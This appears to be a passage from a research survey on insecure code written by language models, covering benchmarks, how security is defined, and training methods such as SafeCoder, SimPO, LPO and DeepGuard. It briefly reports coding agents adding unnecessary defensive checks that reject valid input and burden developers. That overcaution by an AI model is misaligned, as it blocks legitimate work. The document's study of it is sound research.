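| CyberNative, four small open-weight models | not reported | 33.9% | 91.2% |
| CyberNative, six commercial models | 21.8% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
| CWEval, six open-weight models | 49.7% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| BaxBench, Gemma 4 31B | 33.8% | 37.3% | 42.2% |

CyberNative is a collection of programming tasks prone to vulnerabilities, and its rows give the share of programs judged secure. For the other two rows, code must be secure and also work. CWEval counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts passes both kinds of test.

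The rise from 33.9% to 91.2% exaggerates what most users would gain. Some CyberNative tasks require unsafe code, such as copying a long text into a short buffer with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits. A model that follows these instructions exactly is marked insecure. The security labels also come from a small trained classifier, which agreed with human labels on only 83.8% of 142 generated Python programs. On CWEval, which runs the code and attacks it, BRACE beat the general reminder by about 8 percentage points.

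Two further tests on CyberNative show where the improvement comes from. When Xu and colleagues replaced the predicted CWEs with random ones, the secure share fell to 44.2%, so extra text about security wasn't enough. When they gave only the numbers and names of the predicted CWEs, with no descriptions or defences, the share was still 88.0%, so the code models could already defend against those weaknesses once they were named.

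However, the four small code models may not have known which weakness to look for. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, chose the CWEs, and it is more than twice as large as any of them. When the small models had to find and repair the flaws in their own drafts, they reached only 54.9%. The commercial models' results are better evidence of unused knowledge, because a general reminder with no information about the task raised them from 21.8% to 84.3%.

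Blain and Noiseux found much less benefit from a reminder. On 50 of their requests, telling five models to follow security best practices lowered the vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%. The instruction mentioned integer overflow, the flaw in the `malloc` example, but memory-allocation code barely improved, perhaps because the models' habit of writing it insecurely is unusually strong.

Blain and Noiseux then asked the models to review their own flawed programs, and the models identified 70 of 89 as vulnerable. Every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models had the knowledge all along, as Blain and Noiseux claim. Such indiscriminate flagging is plausible, because when Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a judge, it flagged 365 of 400 insecure programs and also 305 of 400 that the dataset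 labels secure.

Models write insecure code partly because they lack security knowledge. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) reports that models that are worse at recognising vulnerabilities tend to write more of them. But reasoning about security doesn't guarantee secure code. In *Decalage* (2026), a general security instruction more than doubled the share of four small models' reasoning that dealt with validation, resource handling and threats. Their code only partly followed that reasoning, and a limited analysis of the usable programs found no clear difference in security.

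The two kinds of failure need different training. A model that writes secure code when reminded mainly has to learn to do so without the reminder. A model that can't tell which weakness is likely to arise in a task also needs examples that teach it to recognise that weakness.

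## Can "secure" be stated precisely enough to train on?

"Secure" can be defined precisely for a single task once someone has decided what the program must protect and what an attacker controls. No general definition settles those questions for every program, and most requests answer neither. Trainers therefore use partial definitions, which miss some flaws and penalise some good code.

### Listed behaviours and unlisted attacks

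A functional test pairs an input with the right result. A program $p$ with $n$ such tests has to satisfy $n$ equations:

$$p(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

A security requirement also covers inputs that nobody has listed:

$$\text{run}(p, a, e) \notin B \quad \text{for every } a \in A \text{ and every } e \in E$$

Here $A$ is the set of inputs an attacker can send, $E$ is the set of conditions the program may run under, and $B$ is the set of outcomes that must never happen. For the download function, $A$ contains any text a visitor can type, $E$ includes whatever is on the server's disk, and $B$ contains any response that reveals a file visitors shouldn't see. Testing can disprove the claim with one successful attack, but it doesn't prove the claim even if a very large number of attacks fail.

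The formula is exact, but users rarely specify $A$, $E$ and $B$ in a request, and the right download function depends on them. If the function is in a script that one person runs on their own laptop, anyone who can type `../../etc/passwd` there can already open that file directly, so the four-line version exposes nothing new. The three extra lines would only stop the owner from fetching a file in a neighbouring folder. On a public server, where visitors are strangers, those lines are essential.

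Symbolic links complicate the public case. A symbolic link is an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder elsewhere. If an administrator shares files by adding a link from `/srv/files/reports` to `/data/reports`, the seven-line function follows the link and rejects the files because they are outside `/srv/files`. Flask's `send_from_directory` checks only the text of the path, so it would send them. But if visitors can upload archives that contain links, one of them could add a link to `/etc/passwd` and download that file through `send_from_directory`.

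The seven-line function also fails if `/srv/files` is itself a link to another disk. It resolves the visitor's path but not the base folder, so it refuses every request.

### What the usual definitions leave out

One definition of secure code is that it contains no known weakness. Wu, Du and colleagues, who train a model with a learned vulnerability detector, call code secure if it contains no known exploit pattern from a defined set of CWE categories. Their training requests cover 24 categories, while one official view of the CWE catalogue lists 944 weaknesses. Even a longer list wouldn't show whether a weakness matters in a particular program. The four-line function matches the description of path traversal whether it runs on the laptop or the server.

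A catalogue entry also doesn't specify how strict the defence should be. One task in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* is to write a JavaScript function that stores values in the headers of a web response. An attacker who can include a line break in a value can add their own header. Given relevant catalogue entries, the model Qwen3-Coder-30B blocked line breaks, but it also accepted only a single language code such as `en-US`. Four of its five attempts failed because they rejected the ordinary list `en-US, en;q=0.9`. A check for line breaks alone passed both the functional and the security tests.

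A rubric written for each task can be more exact. For a function that looks up a user in a database, it might require a parameterised query. But the rubric covers only what its writer thought of, so a function that uses a parameterised query but also returns everyone's password hashes would pass.

*CIPHER* (2026), a test of how models write encryption code, treats code that leaves out a security-critical step as vulnerable unless the prompt explicitly assigns that step elsewhere. This rule covers steps the prompt doesn't mention, but graders still have to decide which steps are critical.

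Given a list of exploits, graders can run each one and see whether it works, but the list may not cover every vulnerability. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark built from real vulnerabilities, counts code as secure if it passes the functional tests and the task's exploit has no effect, but a failed exploit doesn't rule out other vulnerabilities. Farinha (2026) reports in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* that BaxBench runs one to four security tests per scenario. Code gets no credit for defending against attacks outside those tests.

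A written policy comes closest to supplying the missing details. To test how much this helps, Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.5 requirements from a security manual before it wrote 28 BaxBench applications:

| | No requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Working applications | 26 | 21 |
| Working applications that withstood every attack | 17 | 18 |

Among working applications, the secure share rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of applications that were both working and secure rose by only one. Six applications failed functional tests that their counterparts had passed. Two had ordinary bugs, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One of these required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. Another rejected a harmless extra field.

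Farinha, who also wrote the manual, argues that such tests penalise correct code. The argument is convincing for the five-character password but less so for the extra field, which a real user might well send.

Policies also have gaps. In one scenario, the manual had 41 requirements but none about text patterns that take a very long time to match, and the application failed an attack that used them. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compared a general security standard with a security model written for the specific application. The general standard reduced failures from 50 to 42 out of 221 hidden tests, and the best condition still failed 36.

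### Telling the judge what to look for

Wu, Du and colleagues make judging easier by building each training request around one weakness. They start with real vulnerable code whose CWE is known. A language model proposes projects where such code might appear, then writes a request likely to produce the same flaw. The code model receives only the request, while the judge receives the finished program and the CWE.

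Checking for one named flaw is easier than searching for any flaw. Naming the CWE raised the judge's F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms, from 64.0 to 67.9 out of 100. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that, with other models, naming the CWE also lowered the share of correct verdicts based on a wrong explanation, from 34.6% to 26.1%.

This narrows the reward. If the judge checks a download function only for path traversal, the function can log visitors' passwords and still get the full security reward. Training on many requests with different CWEs helps, because the judge may check the code for other requests for the flaw it ignores here. But a flaw outside the 24 categories never directly lowers the reward.

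### What models do when the request is silent

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents add defences that nobody asked for. It used 150 vulnerabilities, 115 of them with public CVE numbers. Security experts built the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java code. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in missing functions (155 missing lines on average), writing whole files (1,782 lines), and rebuilding a larger part of the project (4,120 lines).

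The specifications describe only what the code should do. An agent and then human experts checked that every statement was true of both the vulnerable and the repaired version, so the security decision is left to the model. Hidden tests then run the program and attack it. As a control, the researchers pasted each repair into the vulnerable code as comments and checked that the code still failed the security tests.

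| Model | Functional | Secure and correct | Secure and correct with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not tested |

The reminder was one sentence asking for code that works and has no plausible vulnerabilities. The researchers favoured difficult cases, so these rates don't describe everyday programming, but the models were still inconsistent. Claude Fable 5 wrote working, secure code for all three versions of the same vulnerability in only 18 of 150 cases.

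Models did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were secure and correct. A typical memory-safety defence is a check next to the code it protects. In the image library libheif, for example, a loop had to stop following references when a list was empty. Five of the six models did this, probably because careful programmers write such loops that way anyway.

The models did worst when the defence depended on a policy that the code doesn't show. Only one of 144 attempts avoided exposing private information, and three of 126 avoided server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something it shouldn't.

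One of those tasks closely resembles the download function. LocalAI, a program for running AI models on a server, loads files from addresses that users supply. The specification required the agents to resolve symbolic links and read the file. All six did so, but none checked that the file was inside the models folder, so an attacker could read `/etc/passwd`. The actual fix adds that check.

In another task, all six models wrote code that printed a password in reports that users often publish. But according to the specification, the group of settings that includes the password appears in the reports, so printing every field was a reasonable interpretation.

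The division between local checks and hidden policies isn't perfect. Models avoided code injection, where a program runs an attacker's text as code, in only 4.9% of attempts, although a programmer can often see the danger in the code itself. 21 of the 24 memory-safety scenarios are in C or C++, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the weakness from the effect of the language.

The reminder is better evidence for the division. It raised three of the four models tested to about 50% on memory safety and path handling, but hardly helped with private information or forged requests. A request for secure code doesn't specify which data or addresses are off limits.

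For the same model and task size, working solutions generally took about as many turns (steps such as reading a file or running a command) whether they were secure or vulnerable. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which needed noticeably more turns for secure solutions to the largest tasks. Wu, Ge and colleagues conclude that models make the security choice while writing the code, not in a separate phase.

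*SecureVibe* (2026) reports, however, that among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, the secure ones more often included planning, code and tests aimed at the relevant danger. Both findings can be true, because the number of turns doesn't show what the agent did in them.

### Vague, incomplete and conflicting requests

*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* distinguishes three kinds of risky request. Some are vague, such as asking for a login system without mentioning password protection. Others don't say where the code will run, so an upload service might be open to the public or only to trusted staff. In the third kind, the user asks for something unsafe, such as turning off the check of a website's security certificate.

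The researchers wrote 1,350 requests in nine languages, each with a second version that included security guidance. Eight models answered every version five times. Experts labelled the programs with help from analysers and GPT-5. Without guidance, every model wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time.

Guidance reduced the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. Besides reminding models about security, it added details about where the code would run and rewrote conflicting requests to remove the conflict. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a better specification.

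Guidance helped least with conflicting requests, where the net gain fell to 12 percentage points. As many as 19% of answers to these requests changed from secure to vulnerable, but this doesn't prove that guidance did harm, because a model's answers vary anyway. Without guidance, the models wrote secure code for 48% of these requests. If every answer had a 48% chance of being secure in each round, with or without guidance, about 25% would change from secure to vulnerable by chance.

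The labels depend on unstated context too. An expert who marks an upload service as vulnerable has to assume who can reach it.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a cautious model adds another check to the seven-line download function:

```python
if ".." in name:
    abort(403)
```

These lines stop no new attacks, because the function already blocks every path outside the folder, and they also reject a legitimate file called `report..final.pdf`. A judge that rewards visible caution would still count them as an improvement.

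A check is useful if removing it would let an attacker send an input that does harm. One way to test this is to delete the check and rerun a list of attacks, although this misses any harmful input that isn't on the list. Programmers sometimes duplicate a check in case someone later breaks the first one. A trainer has to decide whether that protection is worth the extra code.

Coding agents already take unnecessary precautions in some places and miss important checks in others. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tested eight models and found that unnecessary precautions were widespread and harmed developers. More capable models weren't reliably better at avoiding them.

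Instructions to agents address this problem only loosely. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) includes a prompt to minimise "abnormal" defensive checks, which leaves agents to judge what is normal. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) has a more precise prompt, which tells agents to check data where it enters the program, avoid repeating checks, and treat any check that rejects valid input as a new bug.

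### Who decides what to reject?

The last rule doesn't settle which inputs are valid. The argument for letting users decide is that they know what the program is for. For example, only the administrator knows whether a link out of the download folder is deliberate. The manual that Farinha used has three levels of strictness, and an organisation chooses one based on the application's exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the possible damage. Farinha had to use the middle level for every task because the benchmarks don't include that information.

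The case for a secure default is that many users can't make this decision. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that agents do most of the design and programming, yet often leave security review to users with little technical involvement. Morkonda and colleagues found a program in which the model had written a comment calling its own code highly insecure but hadn't fixed it. They ask why security isn't an implicit requirement of every request.

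Someone will probably complain if the download function wrongly refuses a file, but a wrongly sent file may go unnoticed until after an attack. This favours a secure default that an informed user can override. For example, the function would refuse links that lead outside the folder unless the administrator asked for them.

Sometimes the model can find the missing context in the project. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a vulnerability-finding agent that first reads the code, documentation and build settings, then writes down what an attacker controls and what the program should protect. Training tasks could include files that give the code model this information. Without them, a reward can only teach the model to guess the usual policy, so it would add the public server's checks to the laptop script.

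## How do training pairs teach the secure version, and what do they teach about length?

Training pairs make the secure version's tokens more probable and, in most methods, the insecure version's tokens less probable. On tests that score code with an analyser, this can cut the share of insecure programs by more than half. The same pairs may also teach a model that longer programs are better, because the secure version is usually longer. Chat models trained on preferences do learn to favour longer answers. It's unclear whether code models learn the same from security pairs, because the main results of studies that train on these pairs don't include the length of the models' programs.

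### Training on the tokens that changed

The two versions of a program in a fix pair are mostly identical. The two download functions share four lines, and training on those lines doesn't teach the model anything about path traversal. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, therefore compared the two versions of each program and gave every token a mask value of 1 if the repair changed it and 0 if not.

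The SVEN method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains two small add-ons called prefixes, one for secure code and one for insecure code, and the user attaches the secure prefix before the model starts writing. Where a token has a mask of 1, training makes it more likely under the matching prefix and less likely under the opposite one. On all other tokens, training keeps the predictions close to those of the original model to preserve its ability to write working code.

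Using 803 hand-checked pairs covering nine CWEs, He and Vechev trained a secure prefix for CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. With the prefix, the share of its programs that were secure, according to CodeQL, rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on HumanEval, a separate set of small programming problems, fell from 14.0% to 11.7%.

One of their tests asks for a function that reads a requested file from a safe folder, much like the download function. The original model often joined the paths without a check. With the trained secure prefix, it almost always called `safe_join`, a library function that raises an error if the path leaves the folder, so the code didn't need a hand-written check.

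He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, moved this idea into ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, SafeCoder, has one loss for each side of the pair. (A loss is a number that training tries to reduce.) For the secure program it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sec}} = -\sum_{t} m_t^{\text{sec}} \, \log P(y_t^{\text{sec}} \mid x, y_{<t}^{\text{sec}})$$

and for the insecure program it is

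$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vul}} = -\sum_{t} m_t^{\text{vul}} \, \log\bigl(1 - P(y_t^{\text{vul}} \mid x, y_{<t}^{\text{vul}})\bigr)$$

$y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $m_t$ is the mask. The upper formula is the usual language-modelling loss, restricted to changed tokens. The lower one, called an unlikelihood loss, grows as the model assigns a higher probability to an insecure token. A token with probability 0.8 adds 1.61 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 0.11.

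The SQL pair suits both formulas. Training makes the `?` in the secure line more likely and the quote mark and `+` in the insecure line less likely.

He and colleagues searched 145 million changes to public GitHub projects for likely security repairs and used CodeQL to confirm that each one removed a flaw. That left 465 good pairs, which they combined with SVEN's and mixed into a much larger set of ordinary requests and answers. Each training step draws one item from the mixture and applies the security losses to a fix pair or the ordinary loss to anything else, so the model keeps training on general tasks while it learns the repairs.

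After ordinary fine-tuning alone, 62.9% of StarCoder-1B's programs were secure. Adding SafeCoder raised this to 92.1% and lowered the HumanEval score from 20.4% to 19.4%. Using SafeCoder without the masks produced only 79.9% secure programs.

### When the insecure program has nothing to discourage

The download pair is harder because its fix only adds code. Every token of the four-line insecure function also appears in the seven-line secure one, so the mask is 1 on the three added lines and 0 everywhere on the insecure side. The unlikelihood loss for this pair is therefore zero, although the four-line function is open to attack.

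He and Vechev noticed a version of this problem. One of their repairs wraps part of a line in a call to `markupsafe.escape`, which stops an attacker from inserting scripts into a web page. The repair only adds characters, so a character-by-character comparison marks nothing in the old program as changed. They solved this by masking individual characters in the secure program but whole lines in the insecure one, so that the old version of the edited line counts as changed. This worked better than using either kind of mask for both programs.

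SafeCoder's solution doesn't help with the download function, because that repair only adds new lines. It compares the tokens of the secure and insecure versions, and He and colleagues describe no special rule for repairs that only add code. Their worked example changes an encryption key from 1024 to 2048 bits, which leaves the code the same length.

Training on only the secure program still teaches the model to avoid the insecure continuation. After the third line, the secure program continues with `path` and the insecure one with `return`. Suppose the model gives `path` a probability of 0.1 and `return` 0.8, as before. If training raises `path` to 0.7, `return` can have at most 0.3, because the probabilities add up to 1.

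A trainer could strengthen this by also adding the first token after the missing check to the mask, in this case the `return` that follows the unchecked path. A token comparison doesn't mark it because `return` occurs in both programs, but at that position it's the insecure choice. Neither SVEN nor SafeCoder includes this step in its description of the masks.

SafeCoder's results suggest that the unlikelihood loss matters, but that its effect depends on the model. When He and colleagues removed it from all pairs, the secure share fell from 92.1% to 87.0% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 79.0% for Phi-2, a general-purpose model. They didn't report results for additive fixes separately.

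### Comparing whole answers

Preference optimisation needs no masks, since it compares the probabilities of two complete answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a widely used version, DPO. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\bigr), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where

- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one
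- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training
- $r(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio, which is above zero if training has made the answer more probable
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely the model should stay to the reference
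- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one does.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model and divided by length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

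Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\beta$ only scales the difference. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the preferred answer should score above the other answer.

The difference between the formulas matters when the answers have unequal lengths. In the earlier example, the insecure program had 30 tokens and a total log-probability of −15, while the secure one had 45 tokens and a total of −18. A loss that compared these totals directly would start with the secure program behind by 3. DPO avoids this because the model and the reference are identical at the start of training, so both log-ratios are zero.

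DPO adds up the changes in log-probability over all tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token in both programs by 0.01, the 45-token secure program gains 0.45 and the 30-token insecure one gains 0.30. The DPO loss falls, although the model has learned nothing about security. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, which rises by 0.01 for both programs, so the difference between them stays the same.

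DPO also doesn't require the secure program to become more probable than the insecure one. If training moves the total log-probability from −18 to −17 for the secure program and from −15 to −16 for the insecure one, the loss falls, but the insecure program is still $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable. In experiments with chat data, Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

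### How a model learns that longer wins

The defence differs between security pairs, but in most of them the preferred version is longer. Making the model more likely to keep writing, whatever the task, would therefore reduce the DPO loss on most pairs at once.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two collections of human preferences, one of conversations and one of summaries. In the conversations, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO training, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data.

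So a small length difference in the training pairs can produce a much larger one in the model's output. Park and colleagues found that answers grew longer as they lowered $\beta$, because a lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model.

Security data has a length gap at least this large. Secure web backends in BaxBench were 5.9% longer than insecure ones, and in DiSCo, a dataset described below, the secure programs have about 15% more lines. Code models won't necessarily double the length of their programs, though, because a function is finished once it returns its result, while a conversation can always continue with another paragraph. The two programs in a security pair are also nearly identical, which makes the defence easier to pick out than whatever makes one chat answer better than another.

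### Pairs that a model writes itself

Real repairs are scarce. SafeCoder collected only 465 pairs from 145 million changes. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *PROSEC*, had models produce repairs instead. Their method, ProSec, starts with an ordinary programming request and a CWE. It has a general language model rewrite the request so that a programmer would be likely to introduce that weakness, without mentioning the danger. ProSec then groups similar requests and keeps one representative from each group.

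The model to be trained then answers these requests several times. When an analyser finds a vulnerability, the model gets its code back with the analyser's report and tries to repair the code. If the analyser finds no vulnerability in the repaired version, that version becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

Xu, Su and colleagues kept the repair step instead of preferring any answer that passed the analyser, because a program can pass by avoiding the dangerous part of the task. In their example, the user asks for a program that lists the files in a chosen folder. A model can avoid command injection by writing a program that always lists a folder called `example`. That program is short and safe, but it doesn't do what the user wanted.

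ProSec then filters the pairs. It discards code with syntax errors, near-duplicate repairs, and repairs that omit unchanged parts of the program. It finds these incomplete repairs partly by searching for phrases such as "remain unchanged" and partly by setting a minimum length. The minimum is reasonable, but it can also remove short secure programs that are complete, which would make the remaining preferred answers longer on average.

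Training on these pairs alone can make a model add defences where they don't belong, such as cleaning text for a web page in a program that only prints to the command line. ProSec therefore includes a second kind of pair, in which the request is ordinary, the preferred answer is ordinary code, and the rejected answer is the repaired code from a related security task.

The model needed these ordinary pairs to keep its programming ability. With 10% of them, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3 wrote vulnerable code only 5.9% of the time but solved just 15.3% of ordinary programming problems. With 70% of them, it wrote vulnerable code 25.6% of the time and solved 45.1% of the problems. Before this training, the figures were 40.8% and 42.8%. The 5.9% rate was probably low mostly because the model had lost much of its ability to program.

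In the main tests, ProSec lowered the share of generated code that was vulnerable from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3 and from 52.0% to 3.5% for CodeLlama-7B, and neither model got worse at ordinary programming problems. Training on SafeCoder's pairs instead lowered it to 44.7% and 40.3%, respectively. But Xu, Su and colleagues measured security and function on different tasks, so the 3.5% figure doesn't show how many of the secure programs worked. The analyser that chose the training pairs also comes from the same project as the security test, so the test favours a model that has learned to avoid the patterns this analyser flags.

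### Preferences over the changed tokens

The secure and insecure answers in a training pair share much of their code. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* that when whole answers are compared, this shared code outweighs the few tokens that determine whether the program is secure. So they combined SimPO with masks like SafeCoder's.

To produce the training data, GPT-4o was told to write a vulnerable Python program, a secure version "with minimal change", and short explanations of both, with no comments in the code. The prompts covered 534 security issues and 75 libraries. Analysers found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs, and in 12.7% after GPT-4o revised them once using the analysers' reports. The resulting dataset, DiSCo, has 9,987 pairs covering 431 CWEs. Its insecure programs average 17.8 lines and its secure ones 20.4.

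A model first learns to write an explanation of the likely danger followed by the secure program. Hasan and colleagues then apply localised preference optimisation (LPO), whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha \sum_t (1 - m_t^w) \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \sum_t m_t^w \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \sum_t m_t^l \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})$$

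The difference $\Delta$ is SimPO's comparison applied only to the changed tokens. The sum multiplied by $\alpha$ is a regulariser that trains the model to keep writing the unchanged parts of the secure answer, including the explanation. Hasan and colleagues found that without it, models drifted towards broken or incoherent code that analysers can mistake for secure code.

For SecurityEval, a set of 121 unfinished Python programs, the table gives the share of programs in which CodeQL or Bandit, a Python analyser, found at least one issue. The last two columns give the share of ordinary problems solved at the first attempt.

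| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on DiSCo | SimPO | LPO | Solved, fine-tuned | Solved, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 29.3% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 14.7% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 32.0% | 11.4% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

SimPO and DPO added almost nothing to plain fine-tuning. LPO reduced insecure code much further and was better than SimPO in 15 of 16 combinations of model and security test, but it lowered Mistral's score on ordinary problems by more than eight points. StarCoder2 also improved when Hasan and colleagues removed every CWE in the test from the training data. In that experiment 16.6% of its programs were insecure, so it hadn't just memorised those weaknesses.

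The comparison with SimPO isn't entirely fair, because LPO used a larger $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and needed a higher learning rate. But another experiment supports using the masks. LPO without the regulariser used the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as SimPO and still reduced the share of insecure programs to 8.0% with StarCoder2, though the share of ordinary problems solved dropped to 27.4%.

When a fix only adds code, as in the download pair, LPO no longer really compares the two programs. No token in the insecure program has a mask of 1, so the second half of $\Delta$ is zero. The first half is a sum of log-probabilities, which can't be above zero, so $\Delta$ can't reach the margin of 5.4 that Hasan and colleagues set. The loss then acts much like ordinary fine-tuning on the three inserted lines. Most DiSCo pairs are probably not like this, since on average 15.6% of the insecure program's tokens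 have a mask of 1.

The masks also leave some length effect in place. On the secure side, 26.1% of tokens have a mask of 1. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, the masked sums divided by length are −0.13 for the secure program and −0.08 for the insecure one. The secure program starts with a lower score because a larger share of it is new, and training can close the gap by making inserted code more probable in general.

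Hasan and colleagues found signs of this when they inspected errors by hand. Some trained models had added more complicated code for the sake of security, such as extra blocks for catching errors. Revising the training data repeatedly had a similar effect. After three rounds instead of one, analysers found problems in only 9.4% of the secure programs, but many had become over-engineered. StarCoder2 trained on them wrote insecure code slightly more often (12.2% instead of 11.4%) and solved fewer ordinary problems (36.5% instead of 38.9%).

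### A separate score for security

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPGUARD*, add a small network, the security analyser, that reads the code model's internal activity and gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Their loss combines three aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + w_{\text{sec}} \max\bigl(0,\; d - (\bar{s}_{\text{sec}} - \bar{s}_{\text{vul}})\bigr) + w_{\text{kl}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{kl}}$$

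$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the ordinary loss on the secure program, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{kl}}$ keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. The middle term compares the two programs' average token scores, $\bar{s}_{\text{sec}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{vul}}$, and is zero once $\bar{s}_{\text{sec}}$ exceeds $\bar{s}_{\text{vul}}$ by at least the margin $d$. The weights $w$ balance the three terms.

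This design can compare the two programs in an additive pair on the lines they share. Both download functions contain the line `return send_file(path)`, but in one it follows a check, so the model's internal activity on that line can differ, and so can the scores. Because the scores are averages, a longer program doesn't automatically score higher.

During training, DeepGuard counts which tokens appear in secure and in insecure examples. It also uses these counts while the model generates an answer, making the "secure" tokens slightly more probable throughout. The increase is larger when the analyser rates the request as risky.

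With all of this, Seed-Coder-8B's secure-and-correct rate rose from 61.8% to 80.7%. But when Huang and colleagues switched off the adjustment made while the model writes, the rate was 61.5%. On this model, the whole gain depended on the adjustment, so training alone hadn't taught the model to choose secure code more often.

The adjustment can also encourage unnecessary code. In the download pair, words such as `realpath` and `abort` occur only in the secure version and would gain probability, while the effects on shared words would roughly cancel out. The model would then favour words used in checks even where no check is needed. This may partly explain why Seed-Coder solved 79.6% of HumanEval problems with the adjustment off and 72.1% with it on.

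Across five models, DeepGuard's secure-and-correct rate was on average 11.9% higher than SVEN's, in relative terms. In the same tests, SafeCoder lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's share of working programs from 91.0% to 63.9%.

### Keeping length out of the lesson

Per-token averaging seems to be the only direct correction for length with results on security pairs. Xu, Su and colleagues trained Phi-3 on ProSec's data with four losses. SimPO did best, and they suggested that this was because length normalisation removes a bias in the data. They also tested ORPO and IPO, two other losses for training on preferences. The table's middle column uses the formulas listed by Meng and colleagues.

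| Loss | Averages over tokens? | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 40.8% |
| DPO | no | 34.7% |
| ORPO | yes | 34.3% |
| IPO | no | 25.9% |
| SimPO | yes | 25.4% |

If the experiment used these standard formulas, averaging doesn't explain the results. ORPO did about as badly as DPO even though it averages, and IPO did about as well as SimPO without averaging. Xu, Su and colleagues also tuned only SimPO's settings extensively. When Hasan and colleagues compared DPO with SimPO on DiSCo, the two were nearly equal. Averaging may still prevent programs from growing longer, but these experiments measured only security and function.

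Some choices in building the datasets limit length indirectly. SafeCoder discards changes that edit more than 40 lines, and DiSCo's prompt asks for minimal changes and no comments. ProSec's ordinary pairs go further by using repaired code as the rejected answer. If that code is longer than the ordinary answer, as repairs usually are, the model sees some examples in which the longer program is rejected. None of the three studies tested how these choices affect the length of the model's programs.

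A stricter control would be to train only on pairs of equal length. This appears to be untested for secure code, and it would leave few pairs to train on. In the PrimeVul test set that Bian and colleagues measured, only 25 of 564 pairs have equal lengths. A trainer could instead balance the data by keeping those 25, the 64 pairs in which the secure version is shorter, and 64 of the 475 in which it is longer. Which version is longer would then no longer predict which is secure, but the trainer would lose 73% of the pairs.

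Most of the lost pairs would also be ones where the repair lengthens the program, for example by adding a missing check. Models seem to do worst on these repairs, so removing the pairs would weaken the training where it's most needed. Counting each of the 64 shorter pairs about seven times would keep all the data, but the model might memorise those few examples.

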